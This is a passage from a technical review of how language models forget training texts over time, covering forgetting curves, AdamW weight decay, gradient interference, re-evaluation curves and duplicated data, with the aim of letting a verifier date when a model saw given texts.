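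This is the most direct evidence against a permanent baseline for text used once, because it compares the model with a nearly identical one instead of comparing different texts. It does not rule out a small permanent baseline. A single batch contains about 2.1 million tokens, far fewer than a whole segment, and a remaining drop too small to see in such a plot could still be measurable over a million sequences.

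In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) varied the timing over much longer periods. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions during only one part of the run. They randomly chose which texts to insert and how often, from once to 256 times. When they inserted the texts only in the first quarter of the run, the final model showed no memorization of them on their tests. When they inserted the texts only in the last quarter, the final model memorized more than a model that saw the same texts spread over the whole run. Because the assignment was random, differences between texts cannot explain this result.

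Forgetting also starts fast and then slows when a model learns a series of different tasks. *FOREVER* (2026) found that, over ten consecutive tasks, the loss on earlier material rose about seven times faster per step in the early phase than later. However, the new data in that setting differ in kind from the old, which can itself cause forgetting.

| Study | Model | Text inserted | Measure | Shape |
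|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tirumala and colleagues | 125M to 13B, many epochs | Validation set, once | Share of tokens predicted correctly | Fast decline to a baseline that rises with model size |
| Chang and colleagues | OLMo 1B and 7B | Invented descriptions, mostly ten times | Share of log-probability gain left | Straight line against log steps, followed for 1,500 steps |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | OLMo 2 1B, retrained | Whole batches, once | Loss, compared with a model that never saw them | Lowest after 25 steps, then back to the unseen level |
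| Wei and colleagues | Hubble 1B | Texts used 1 to 256 times in one part of the run | Loss, choices and generated answers | First-quarter insertions gone by the end |

### Four formulas and the dates they imply

Let A be the memorization at its peak and M(t) the amount left t steps later. The main candidates for the curve are

- exponential: M(t) = A · e^(−t/τ)
- power law: M(t) = A · (t/t₀)^(−α)
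- logarithmic: M(t) = A · [1 − a · log₁₀(t/t₀)]
- decay to a baseline: M(t) = B + (A − B) · e^(−t/τ)

Here τ sets the speed of exponential decay, and α and a set the speed of the other two. B is the baseline, and t₀ is the age at which the power-law and logarithmic curves start. An exponential curve loses the same fraction every thousand steps. A power-law curve loses the same fraction each time the age grows tenfold, so it never reaches zero. The logarithmic curve, which Chang and colleagues fitted, loses the same amount each time the age grows tenfold and reaches zero at a definite age.

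AdamW gives some reason to expect an exponential fade, because weight decay shrinks the direct contribution of each past update by a small fraction at every step. But *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that old data also affect the final weights indirectly, by changing the course of later training. The OLMo measurements do not fit a simple exponential. An exponential that falls to 60% after 100 steps would fall to 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, after 1,000, whereas the fitted line gives 35%.

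The other three are harder to tell apart. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the peak is left after 1,000 steps under every formula, that t₀ is 10 steps and that the baseline is 20% of the peak. (This makes α about 0.15 and a exactly 0.25.) A verifier who measures how much is left would then infer these ages, in steps:

| Share of the peak left | Exponential | Decay to a baseline | Logarithmic | Power law |
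|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1,320 | 1,410 | 2,510 | 4,400 |
| 25% | 2,000 | 2,830 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 3,320 | No possible age | 39,800 | 44 million |

With 25% left, the estimates range from 2,000 to 100,000 steps, which in Pythia would mean anywhere from two segments ago to most of the run ago. But between 10 and 1,500 steps, roughly the range of the OLMo experiment, the logarithmic and power-law curves in this example differ by at most about four percentage points, so data that fit one well will usually fit the other.

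A researcher needs old data with known dates from a comparable run to choose between them. Pythia's public training order provides this. In a disputed run, the trainer supplies the dates, so a verifier who used them to calibrate the curve would be assuming part of what needs checking.

### How the error grows with age

Even with the right formula, old data are harder to date because the curve is flatter there. For small errors,

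error in age ≈ error in M / steepness of the curve at that age

For the logarithmic curve, the steepness is inversely proportional to age, so the error in the date is a fixed percentage of the age. For the exponential curve, the error doubles with every half-life. The next table uses the same four example curves and assumes a standard error of 1% of the peak:

| True age in steps | Exponential | Decay to a baseline | Logarithmic | Power law |
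|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±30 | ±35 | ±90 | ±130 |
| 5,000 | ±460 | No upper limit | ±460 | ±850 |
| 10,000 | No upper limit | No upper limit | ±920 | ±1,900 |
| 50,000 | No upper limit | No upper limit | ±4,600 | ±12,000 |

"No upper limit" means the remaining memorization, or its distance from the baseline, is smaller than the measurement error. The verifier can then say the data are at least a few thousand steps old, but not how much older.

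For an error of 1%, the verifier needs about 222,000 training texts and as many validation texts, assuming a peak effect of 0.015 per token and noise of 0.05 in a single text's change in loss, as in the earlier sample-size example. A regular Pythia segment has enough sequences for this. The table is still somewhat optimistic for old data, because the loss on the same text varies more between checkpoints that are further apart.

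If only one text is measured, a result one standard error too high would make a forgotten text look as if the model had just trained on it several times. None of the four formulas can give a useful date from such a measurement.

The two tables also show that the choice of curve affects the estimate more than measurement error does. For a group with 25% left, a 1% measurement error shifts the logarithmic estimate of 10,000 steps by about 920 steps, while replacing the logarithmic curve with the power law shifts it by 90,000. Once the group is large, knowing the curve better improves the estimate much more than adding texts.

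### Texts that vanish and return

All these formulas describe a smooth decline, but a model's memory of an individual text does not fade smoothly, at least when the test is whether the model can recite it.

Leybzon and Kervadec examined the OLMo 7B checkpoint three-quarters of the way through training, which could recite 24,687 of their sequences. The previous checkpoint could not recite 19% of these, and the next could not recite 18%. One would expect such similar percentages if many sequences were near the threshold for recitation and chance determined which of them a given checkpoint could recite, but not if forgetting were steady.

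Of the 4,722 sequences that were newly recitable, only 129 had never been recitable before. Of the 4,538 that then stopped being recitable, only 102 never became recitable again at a later checkpoint. The latest checkpoint at which a sequence became recitable is therefore a poor guide to when the model trained on it. These counts do not give a forgetting curve by age, because Leybzon and Kervadec did not look up when the model trained on each sequence.

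One possible explanation is that the model trained on another copy in the meantime. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, tried to rule this out. They used deduplicated data, left out simple, repetitive text, and checked their results on sequences that shared no run of 30 or more tokens with other training text. They compared Pythia 1B checkpoints from step 10,000 to step 43,000 and repeated the analysis on Amber 7B, whose data order is also public. At each checkpoint they gave the model 32 tokens and counted how many edits would turn its continuation into the 64 tokens that came next in the training text.

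The model's continuations of some sequences were far from correct at step 10,000 but nearly correct several thousand steps later, even though it had not trained on those sequences again. The researchers call this latent memorization. They could also produce it by adding a little random noise to the weights at step 10,000. They made 200 such variants and kept the best continuation for each sequence. This failed on sequences the model had never seen, and on seen sequences it never came to recite. So the information was already in the weights, and later training only happened to expose it.

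Duan and colleagues also found no trend in the average number of edits as training went on, and they argue that these sequences do not follow the usual forgetting curves. The loss could still have faded, because small changes in loss rarely alter what a model recites. The sequences also came from early in training, so some of the fast initial decline may have happened by step 10,000.

Their loss measurements are more useful for dating. Latently memorized sequences had a much lower loss than other sequences, so loss can reveal a trace that recitation misses. But a trace that persists for tens of thousands of steps would make an old text look recent. Loss is therefore better evidence that a model trained on such a text than of when it did.

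Biderman and colleagues used partly trained Pythia models to predict which sequences the finished models would recite. The finished models could still recite most of the sequences that a partly trained model could, but they could also recite many that checkpoints from early in training could not.

In some cases, training on later data makes a model reproduce a text it had stopped reproducing. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages into which they had inserted real email addresses, each used only once. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small dataset.) They saved a checkpoint after every tenth of the training and prompted each one 25,000 times with random web text to see which addresses it would output. Some addresses did not appear at the first checkpoint after the model trained on them,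 but did at a later one. Others appeared, disappeared and then appeared again.

Related text usually caused this delayed memorization. The researchers found 177 such addresses across their runs. For each one, they returned to the checkpoint before the address became extractable, removed the new training text that overlapped with the names in it, and trained again. Only 10 of the addresses still became extractable. Training on one John's address could thus make another John's address extractable, and a verifier who dated an address by when it first became extractable would choose the wrong segment.

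Borkar and colleagues used fine-tuning with batches of eight sequences, so such effects may be weaker in pretraining, where each text has far less influence on an update. They also measured extraction rather than loss.

Whether these irregularities spoil a group average depends on whether the texts in the group move together. If r is the share of the noise variance common to all n texts, and s is the noise for one text, the variance of their mean is

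s² · [(1 − r)/n + r]

When the texts fluctuate independently, r is zero and the noise shrinks with the square root of n. If sequences become recitable about as often as they stop being recitable, those changes then largely cancel out. But if s is 0.05 and just 1% of the variance is shared, the noise never falls below 0.005, however many texts the verifier adds. That is a third of the illustrative peak effect of 0.015, and it would make any date beyond the steep early part of the curve very uncertain.

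If examples are sampled at random from a well-shuffled segment, any shift in their losses as a group should mostly appear in a matched validation set too. This is less likely for a collection of emails from one company or papers on one subject. Later training on similar material can lower the loss on all of them at once, as with the unused arXiv papers in the OLMo 2 experiment. Without validation texts that are equally similar to that material, the group would seem to have been used in training more recently than it was.

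## What sets the speed of forgetting

A model forgets a text because later training steps change its weights. Under AdamW, each step shrinks all the weights slightly (weight decay) and adds an update from a new batch, which can undo part of what the model learned from an older one (interference). The learning rate scales both effects, so the learning rate schedule also affects how much the model retains from each batch at the end of training.

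### Weight decay

AdamW changes the weights at step t by the rule

θₜ = (1 − ηₜλ) θₜ₋₁ − ηₜ uₜ

Here ηₜ is the learning rate, λ is the weight-decay setting, and uₜ is the direction that the optimizer computes from recent gradients. The first term shrinks every weight by the fraction ηₜλ, and the second adds the new update. Two steps from the starting weights θ₀ give

θ₂ = (1 − η₂λ)(1 − η₁λ) θ₀ − (1 − η₂λ) η₁u₁ − η₂u₂

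The second step has shrunk the first update once, and every further step shrinks it again. If xᵢ stands for the rescaled update −uᵢ/λ, the weights after T steps are

θ_T = c₀θ₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_T x_T

cᵢ = ηᵢλ · (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) ⋯ (1 − η_Tλ)

and c₀ is the product of all T shrinking factors. The coefficients add up to 1, so the final weights are a weighted average of the starting weights and all the rescaled updates. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, credit Wang and Aitchison (2024) with this way of reading AdamW and use the version above, which allows the learning rate to change.

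In each coefficient, ηᵢλ is the weight of update i when it entered the average, and the product is the share of that weight that remains after later steps. At a constant learning rate, the share remaining after k steps is (1 − ηλ)ᵏ, or about e^(−kηλ). About 37% remains after 1/(ηλ) steps, which is the AdamW timescale. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, the timescale is about 33,000 steps, and 74% of an update remains after 10,000 steps.

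Published sources give different weight decays for Pythia. EleutherAI's *1B deduped*, the configuration file for the retrained 1-billion-parameter model, gives 0.1, with a learning rate that peaks at 0.00025 and falls along a cosine curve to 0.000025. Biderman and colleagues list a smaller weight decay in their paper, and Eichin and colleagues used 0.01 in their simulated updates. The configuration file is probably right, since it contains the settings for that run. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), which checked EleutherAI's training logs for five Pythia sizes against the published configurations, also gives 0.1. It describes the decay as decoupled, meaning it acts directly on the weights as in AdamW, although the configuration file lists the optimizer as Adam.

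The peak learning rate differs between sizes, and so does the timescale:

| Model | Peak learning rate | Timescale at peak | Left after 10,000 steps at peak | Left of the first update at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.001 | 10,000 steps | 37% | 0.04% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.00025 | 40,000 steps | 78% | 14% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.0002 | 50,000 steps | 82% | 21% |

The last column accounts for the falling learning rate. Lower learning rates, rather than size, may therefore explain part of the longer memory of larger Pythia models. A fair test of the effect of size would have to hold the timescale fixed.

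Weight decay cannot explain most of the early fading. In the OLMo experiment with invented facts, about two-thirds of the gain disappeared within 1,000 steps, but weight decay at the worked example's settings would shrink an update by only 3% over the same period. An update's effect on the loss can mostly disappear while the update itself remains almost intact in the weights.

### Interference from later gradients

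Interference happens when a later training step moves the weights against the direction that lowered the loss on an older text, which raises that loss again.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, show how this happens in a very simple model. The model turns each context into a list of numbers, its activations, and multiplies them by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Training changes only this matrix. Suppose that the model has just learned that a certain context continues with "Mars", and then trains on another context that continues with a different word. This second step lowers the score of "Mars" in the first context by

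γ × p × s

where γ is the learning rate, p is the probability the model gave to "Mars" in the second context, and s is the dot product of the two contexts' activations, a measure of how similar they are. The model has learned that "Mars" was wrong in the second context, and because the contexts share activations, the correction also affects the first.

Their forgetting theorem adds up these corrections. If p is at least c_min and s is at least ε for every other text, then after m steps

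score of "Mars" ≤ earlier score − γ · m · ε · c_min

The theorem guarantees some forgetting but barely constrains its speed. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c_min can be at most 0.00002, so the guaranteed decline is tiny. Most of the actual decline comes from contexts in which the model gives "Mars" a high probability. The theorem also assumes that no other text continues with "Mars", that all the activations overlap positively, and that each batch contains a single text. In ordinary training, other texts do continue with "Mars", and training on them raises its score again.

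The proof also doesn't depend on the model having trained on the first context. The score of "Mars" would also fall in a model that had never seen that context, so the theorem alone doesn't prove forgetting in the causal sense. But the formula for a single step suggests why the gap between the two models should close. The model that learned the text gives "Mars" a higher probability in similar contexts, so it receives larger corrections there. These corrections should come more often when the text resembles common material, so some declines should be faster than others. A mixture of fast and slow declines starts steeply and then flattens, as the measured forgetting curves do.

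Ghosal and colleagues also studied interference by training a small model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and repeating one story every 40 steps. The loss on that story fell at each repetition and rose in between, and these swings remained large late in training. They then trained a modified model in which each story activated its own subset of reserved neurons that stayed off for most other stories. The swings became smaller, and the loss on the repeated story stayed lower. Weight decay cannot account for swings this fast, because it would remove only about 2% of an update in 40 steps, even at the highest learning rate and weight decay they tried for the modified model.

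For ordinary pretraining, the best evidence comes from Eichin and colleagues' decomposition of Pythia's loss, which measures interference and weight decay separately. In the 1-billion-parameter model, updates from other data helped recitable texts with many copies up to step 128, then worked against them from step 256, increasingly so until the end of training. Weight decay also worked against these texts. For recitable texts with at most five copies, the average effect of other data stayed near zero, and the effect of weight decay in the lower layers faded to nearly zero in the second half of the run.

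Eichin and colleagues conclude that the heavily copied texts need their copies because other training keeps overwriting them, while the rare ones depend on directions in the weights that other updates hardly change. The model may therefore forget two texts at quite different speeds even if it can recite them equally well. A rare text that depends on one of these directions could seem recent long after the model was trained on it.

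Weight decay worked against the memorized texts mostly in the lowest layers of the model, where the loss on those texts was also most sensitive to changes in the weights. This effect was weaker in larger models, and in the largest ones analyzed this way, weight decay slightly helped the memorized texts on average. Recitation depended on very few weights. Late in training, setting 0.002% of the 1-billion-parameter model's weights to zero stopped it from reciting the sampled texts, while the loss on the comparison texts changed by less than 0.1.

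These results cannot show how fast the model forgets an ordinary text. For texts the final model could not recite, agreement with their own update was about 0.18. If each of 1,000 later updates were as large as the text's own contribution, an average agreement of only −0.00009 would be enough to undo half of its effect. A sample of 32 texts per class could not distinguish that value from zero. Setting the weight decay to 0.01 makes the decay's contribution to the loss too small, but this is less of a problem here because agreement depends on direction, which the setting hardly affects.

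### Why the schedule matters

Models forget older data faster at a high learning rate, so forgetting depends more on the sum of the learning rates over the steps since the model saw a text than on the number of those steps.

In the Pythia 1B configuration, the second half of the run accounts for 24% of the learning rate summed over all steps, and the steps after 100,000 account for 9%. The update from a batch at step 100,000 is scaled by 29% of the peak learning rate, but later training disturbs what the model learned from that batch much less than what it learned from a batch at the start. The same number of steps can therefore cause much more forgetting early in the run than near the end.

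Weight decay and the learning-rate schedule together do not predict which data leave the strongest trace. For the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 95,000, the coefficient of an update from step 65,000 is about 40% larger than that of the newest update, because the learning rate was higher at step 65,000. Yet Lesci and colleagues found the strongest effects in the most recent segments. A prediction also needs a term for updates that have lost their usefulness since they were applied.

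### The re-evaluation curve

Bergsma and colleagues, who work at the chip company Cerebras, measured how much of each batch survives to the end of a run. Their re-evaluation curve is

L_re(t) = L(Bₜ; θ_T), for t = 1, …, T

that is, the final model's loss on every training batch, in the order of training. A forgetting curve follows the same data across many checkpoints, whereas a re-evaluation curve needs only the last checkpoint. All the batches must come from the same distribution, since otherwise differences in difficulty would look like differences in retention. The researchers also smoothed the curves, typically over 100 steps. If the model retained all batches equally, the curve would be flat.

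They computed 578 curves under different optimizer settings, for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters trained on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. About 20 is the usual estimate for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation, but developers often train small models on far more to improve them. The final model did about as well on early batches as on unseen text. The curve then fell into a valley for batches from later in the run, and the valley's position depended on the settings.

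In one set of runs, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps. The re-evaluation curve reached its lowest point before the drop and rose afterwards, even though the ordinary training loss fell quickly after the drop. To test whether this valley marks the data that affect the model most, the researchers trained ten 610-million-parameter models, giving each the same 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text in a different tenth of the run. The model that received them in the valley had the lowest loss on unseen text of that kind. The result was the same for two other schedules, in which the learning rate declined steadily to a tenth of its peak or to zero. The valley is therefore unlikely to be there just because some batches happened to be easy.

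#### What controls the shape

For a given type of schedule, the shape of the curve depends mainly on the AdamW timescale as a fraction of the run:

τ = 1/(ηλT) = B/(ηλD)

Here B is the batch size, D is the total amount of training data in the same units, and η is the peak learning rate. In 610-million-parameter models, the researchers changed the learning rate, weight decay or batch size, and the curves matched whenever τ matched. A longer timescale moved the valley earlier. With similar τ and 20 tokens per parameter, a 3.3-billion-parameter model had almost the same curve as a 111-million-parameter model trained with a thousandth of the computation.

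Adam's running averages had little effect on the shape of the curves, even when the average of past gradients was switched off. Very large batches did change the shape. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 610-million-parameter model's curves matched for batches of up to 2,016 sequences but not for batches of 8,064, which is beyond the size at which larger batches start to waste data.

To predict the curve before training, Bergsma and colleagues use the formula

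predicted curve = 1 − c(t)^p · t^m

where t now runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end, and c(t) is the coefficient from the AdamW average, rescaled. A value of 1 means that the loss is back at its baseline. They set p to 0.5 because changing it made little difference, so m does most of the work. A large m keeps the predicted curve near 1 for most of the run, whatever the coefficients are, and lets it fall only near the end.

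The factor t^m represents what the researchers call minimizer drift. The loss on each batch has its own low points, and the batch's update moves the weights toward the nearest one. Later updates move the weights elsewhere, where the nearest low point for the same batch may lie in another direction. The old update is still in the average, but it now lowers the batch's loss less, or even raises it. This is interference described in terms of the weights' position. In a simplified model, the drift grows with the learning rate times the curvature of the loss, summed over the remaining steps. This model explains why a correction is necessary, but the power law t^m is a fit to the measured curves.

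A comparison of two 3.9-billion-parameter runs supports this explanation. Both used the same data, learning rate, weight decay and batch size, so their AdamW coefficients were identical. One started from random weights and the other from a model already trained on about 900 billion tokens. The pretrained model's curve followed the coefficients closely from the beginning, while the new model's curve followed them only near the end, as one would expect if its weights were still changing a lot before then.

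The exponent m depends on the timescale and on the number of tokens per parameter. The researchers fitted this relationship, a power law in both quantities, on 111-million-parameter models and then applied it to larger ones. The correlation between predicted and measured curves was 96.6% at the original size and between 97.5% and 98.7% at four larger sizes, up to 3.3 billion parameters. For the 610-million-parameter models, they also tested what happens when the prediction leaves something out:

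| Information used to choose m | Correlation with the measured curves |
|---|---|
| None, the same m for every run | 84.1% |
| Tokens per parameter | 90.6% |
| Timescale | 97.7% |
| Both | 98.4% |

Increasing the number of tokens per parameter moves the valley slightly later and has a clearer effect on its depth. Models trained on more tokens per parameter had shallower valleys, so each batch left a weaker trace. A shorter timescale made the valley narrower and deeper, while the total drop over the whole run stayed about the same.

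This also complicates comparisons between Pythia sizes. All of them trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter for the smallest model in the main suite and 25 for the largest. The small models have weak memory, as expected from so much training relative to their size. The newer Olmicro models were all trained on more than 1,500 tokens per parameter, which is above the range in the study, so their memory traces may also be faint.

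### One level of loss, two dates

Because the curve often reaches its minimum before the end of training, data used before the minimum can show the same drop in loss as data used after it. The following example applies the prediction formula to a run of 100,000 steps whose learning rate falls linearly to zero. It ignores the warm-up and assumes τ = 0.1 and m = 2.

| Step at which the model saw the data | Predicted drop, as a share of the largest |
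|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3% |
| 40,000 | 19% |
| 50,000 | 36% |
| 68,000 | 76% |
| 84,000 | 100% |
| 95,000 | 76% |
| 99,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0% |

A verifier who measures 76% of the largest drop cannot tell whether the model trained on the data at step 68,000 or step 95,000. At 36 or 37%, the two possible steps are 49,000 apart. Testing more texts would make the measurement more precise but would not remove the ambiguity. An earlier checkpoint could remove it. By step 80,000, for example, the model would have trained on the data if it was used at step 68,000, but not if it was used at step 95,000.

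The last row has a zero because a batch hardly moves the weights when the learning rate is near zero, so it leaves almost no mark even though no later training has overwritten it. Bergsma and colleagues use this to explain a result from Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released in 2024. Meta added the training questions of GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, at the end of training. The 8-billion-parameter model improved a lot on the test questions, but the 405-billion-parameter model did not. The larger model's learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero over the last 40 million tokens, which was about three steps with batches of 16 million tokens. The explanation fits the result, but nobody has confirmed it by retraining the model with a higher rate, and a model that large may also have had less to gain from the questions.

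In a case like this, a test based on loss could easily miss the data from the last few steps, so a verifier should not take a missing drop there as evidence that the trainer left those data out. The problem is smaller when the learning rate stays well above zero. In the first release of Pythia, the learning rate decayed to zero for the two largest models and to a tenth of its peak for the smaller ones. When Biderman and colleagues retrained the suite, they used a final rate of a tenth of the peak for every model. The test should therefore give quite different results on the last batches of the old and new 12-billion-parameter models, even if the runs were otherwise identical.

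Even if the learning rate ends at a tenth of its peak, the newest data may not show the largest drop. For the Pythia 1B configuration, leaving aside the second pass over the data, the AdamW coefficient is largest near step 65,000, and the last update has 29% as much weight. With m = 1, the formula predicts the largest drop near step 98,000, and data from the last step would show the same drop as data from about step 79,000. With m = 2, the drop grows until the end of the run, so this ambiguity disappears. Dating data in this model therefore requires measuring its re-evaluation curve or estimating m well.

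### Predicting the curve from disclosed settings

The shape of the curve depends on the learning-rate schedule, weight decay, batch size, number of tokens and number of parameters, all of which a trainer can easily disclose. A verifier who knows these can compute the AdamW coefficients without seeing any training data. The verifier could also train a small model with the same schedule, timescale and tokens per parameter, and measure its curve directly. Either way, the verifier would not need to rely on the trainer's own dates to calibrate the curve.

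The earlier history of the learning rate matters little. Bergsma and colleagues compared a schedule that went up and down repeatedly with one that stayed flat for most of the run. The schedules were identical over the last 20% of training, and the curves became identical there after a short transition. The prediction also held for different kinds of data. In further training of the 3.9-billion-parameter model, the loss on inserted mathematical text closely followed the curve for ordinary text at the same position.

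However, a correlation of 98% doesn't guarantee precise dating, because it measures whether two curves rise and fall together, regardless of their depth. In the example with a run of 100,000 steps, the curves for m = 2 and m = 3 have a correlation of about 98%. But on the early side of the valley, one curve reaches half its largest drop near step 57,000 and the other near step 64,000. In a run with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, an error of 7,000 steps would place the data seven segments from its true position.

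The formula also does not predict the depth of the valley, which a verifier needs to know to turn a measured drop into a date. A fit for one schedule loses some accuracy on another. When the researchers applied the relationship from linear schedules to cosine schedules, the correlation was 94.2%, compared with 97.8% after a new fit. They tested predictions only for AdamW, though they expect other optimizers with weight decay, such as the MuonClip optimizer of the Chinese model Kimi K2, to allow the same averaging.

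Finally, the verifier needs the correct training settings. If the weight decay of Pythia 1B were 0.01 instead of 0.1, its timescale at the peak learning rate would be 400,000 steps, almost three times the length of the run. The update with the largest coefficient would then be near step 12,500 instead of step 65,000. A verifier given the wrong weight decay would expect a different curve and could reject an honest data list or accept a false one.

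## Repeated, staged and merged training data

The curves and predictions so far mostly assume that a model trains on each text once, in one well-shuffled pass, and that the verifier tests a checkpoint from that pass. In practice, training data contain many copies and near copies, developers change the mix of data partway through, and the model they release is often an average of several checkpoints. All of this can make data appear to have been used earlier or later in training than they were.

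### Texts with more than one date

A text that occurs r times in the training data has r dates, and its loss reflects all of them. If the effects simply add up, the memorization left at step T is

M(T) = A₁ f(T − t₁) + A₂ f(T − t₂) + … + A_r f(T − t_r)

Here tᵢ is the step at which the model saw copy i, Aᵢ is the peak effect of that copy, and f(k) is the share of the peak left after k steps. A single measurement of M is not enough to recover r separate dates.

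In the OLMo 2 experiment, the effects did roughly add up. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times, and the effect per token grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.0232 for one copy to 0.0802 for four and 0.7258 for 32. This makes repeated papers much easier to detect. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unused papers, the test detected 6% of the papers inserted once and 79% of those inserted eight times, although the 79% figure is rough because it comes from only about 100 pairs.

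Repetition also makes the papers harder to date. Documents inserted once kept 68% of their peak effect after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Four copies inserted 12,000 to 16,000 steps ago, with equal peaks, would together keep about 76% of one peak, so they would look like a single copy from the last couple of thousand steps.

Many texts appear more than once in training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested whether OLMo 3 could continue 1,000 passages from its training data. Only 86 of the 100-token sequences appeared once in that data. The model reproduced the true continuation in 0.2% of attempts for sequences that appeared once and in 2.8% for those with at least ten copies.

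Closely spaced checkpoints help, because each exposure should produce its own memorization delta. Banaei and colleagues also inserted Wikipedia text that was already in the data for both training stages. One more exposure raised its log-probability by 0.0164 per token, compared with 0.0182 for new Wikipedia pages. A verifier can therefore detect a text in the declared segment even if the model has seen it before, but the test cannot establish that the model saw it only in that segment.

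### When a model forgets repeated texts

The most detailed study of how long the effect of repeated examples lasts is *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, which concerns benchmark questions that leak into training data. It inserted a mix of questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random positions in the training data, between 4 and 144 times each. It then measured how much better the model did on these questions than on 10,000 similar ones kept out of the data.

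They measured the amount of training in multiples of "Chinchilla", a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter that is named after a DeepMind model. For their smallest model, with 124 million parameters, one Chinchilla is about 2.5 billion tokens.

Larger models gained more from the same leaked questions. After 7 billion tokens of training, four copies of a question raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in a 124-million-parameter model and by 20 points in a 1.6-billion-parameter model. Gains also grew with the number of copies, from 11 points with four copies to 51 with 144 in a 350-million-parameter model. More training data reduced the gain. In the smallest model, 12 copies gave an advantage of 18 points at twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, but no clear advantage at 15 times that amount, or nearly 40 billion tokens.

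To check whether forgetting was the reason, the researchers trained the smallest model again and inserted all the copies between the first and second Chinchilla. One Chinchilla later, the gap in loss between inserted and unused questions had shrunk a lot, but accuracy was still higher on the inserted questions at every level of repetition. After five Chinchilla of further training, accuracy on the inserted questions was no better than on the unused ones, even for questions the model had seen 144 times.

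Forgetting here was measured by accuracy, so a small difference in loss could remain. The result also depends on training with new data. When the model instead cycled through the same 100 million tokens, the gap in loss levelled off above zero. This may explain part of the forgetting baseline that Tirumala and colleagues found, since they trained for many epochs on a small dataset.

Five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data is about 100 tokens per parameter. If that ratio held for Pythia, the 70-million-parameter model would forget such questions within about 3,300 steps, while the 12-billion-parameter model would need four times the length of its training run. This is a long extrapolation from one small model, but an experiment on OLMo gives it some support. The researchers took intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 1B and 7B, inserted four benchmarks four times each, and resumed training.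 The 7B model had 5.9 times as many parameters as the 1B model and needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget the same share.

In the 7B model, the insertions raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After 25,000 more steps, which was 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. On two of the benchmarks, accuracy no longer differed significantly from the uncontaminated model's, and on the other two it was still about 2 points higher.

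In the smaller models, questions with copies spread evenly over the run had a larger advantage than questions with copies mostly near the end. A verifier who assumed that the strongest trace was the most recent would wrongly conclude that the evenly spread copies were used later. The effect of spacing may be specific to long runs or to benchmark questions, since in the OLMo 2 experiment four copies of a paper had about the same effect whether they were spread out (0.080) or packed into 1% of the stage (0.076).

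To compare forgetting with weight decay, the researchers also continued training the contaminated 124-million-parameter model with four weight-decay settings and tracked the gap in loss for the questions repeated 144 times. Stronger decay made the model forget faster, but at every setting the gap shrank faster than the old updates did. The model also forgot without any weight decay, which is consistent with interference from later gradients.

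They therefore suggest using the cumulative weight decay, the product of all the shrinking factors since an update, as a limit on how long the update's data can remain detectable. By this measure, OLMo 7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end of the run, and Llama 3 405B had forgotten the first 10%, assuming a weight decay of 0.1. A verifier can easily calculate this from the disclosed settings, as a warning about which data were used too early in training to date. It is still a rule of thumb based on benchmark questions in a small model, and the researchers caution that models may forget random strings or personal details differently.

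### Near copies

Suppose one website's version of a news story appears in segment 20 of the training data, and another site's lightly edited version appears in segment 60. The loss on the second version drops during segment 20, long before its declared date. A verifier who tests the second version on segment 20 could wrongly conclude that the trainer left it off the list for that segment. If the near copy instead comes after the declared date, it refreshes the trace and makes the text look as if it was used more recently than it was.

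Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much near copies of a passage contribute to its memorization compared with exact copies. They continued training four models of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters on artificial 100-token passages and altered copies of them, then tested how easily they could tell the trained passages from unused ones. A copy with 10 tokens replaced was equivalent to 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and a copy with half of the tokens replaced was equivalent to 0.13 to 0.19. If an exact copy lowers a text's loss by 0.015 per token, a lightly edited copy might therefore lower it by about 0.009, which is easy to detect across a large group of texts.

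Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning in these models, but that may change with scale. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that as models become more capable, texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact copies. A document's format also matters. When Banaei and colleagues trained on the LaTeX source of arXiv papers, text extracted from the PDFs gained about 35% as much as the source itself, with a wide margin of error (10 to 53%).

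Removing duplicate documents does not remove near copies. In SlimPajama, a large dataset that had already been deduplicated, Shilov and colleagues found that a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 copies with about 10% of the tokens changed.

A verifier can search for overlaps before choosing which texts to test. The verifier should also search for copies of the validation texts, because if the model has trained on a near copy of one, the comparison loss is too low and the estimated effect too small. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training data for shared passages of at least 40 words, and replaced 156 candidate documents that were not new.

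The contamination study needed much stricter filtering, because benchmarks often contain several versions of one question. The researchers removed 29,756 of the 33,410 questions in one benchmark, Social-I-QA. They then tested the filtering with a model so contaminated that it answered over 97% of the inserted questions correctly. It scored 42.2% on unused questions, compared with 41.9% for a clean model, so training on the inserted questions had given it almost no help with the others.

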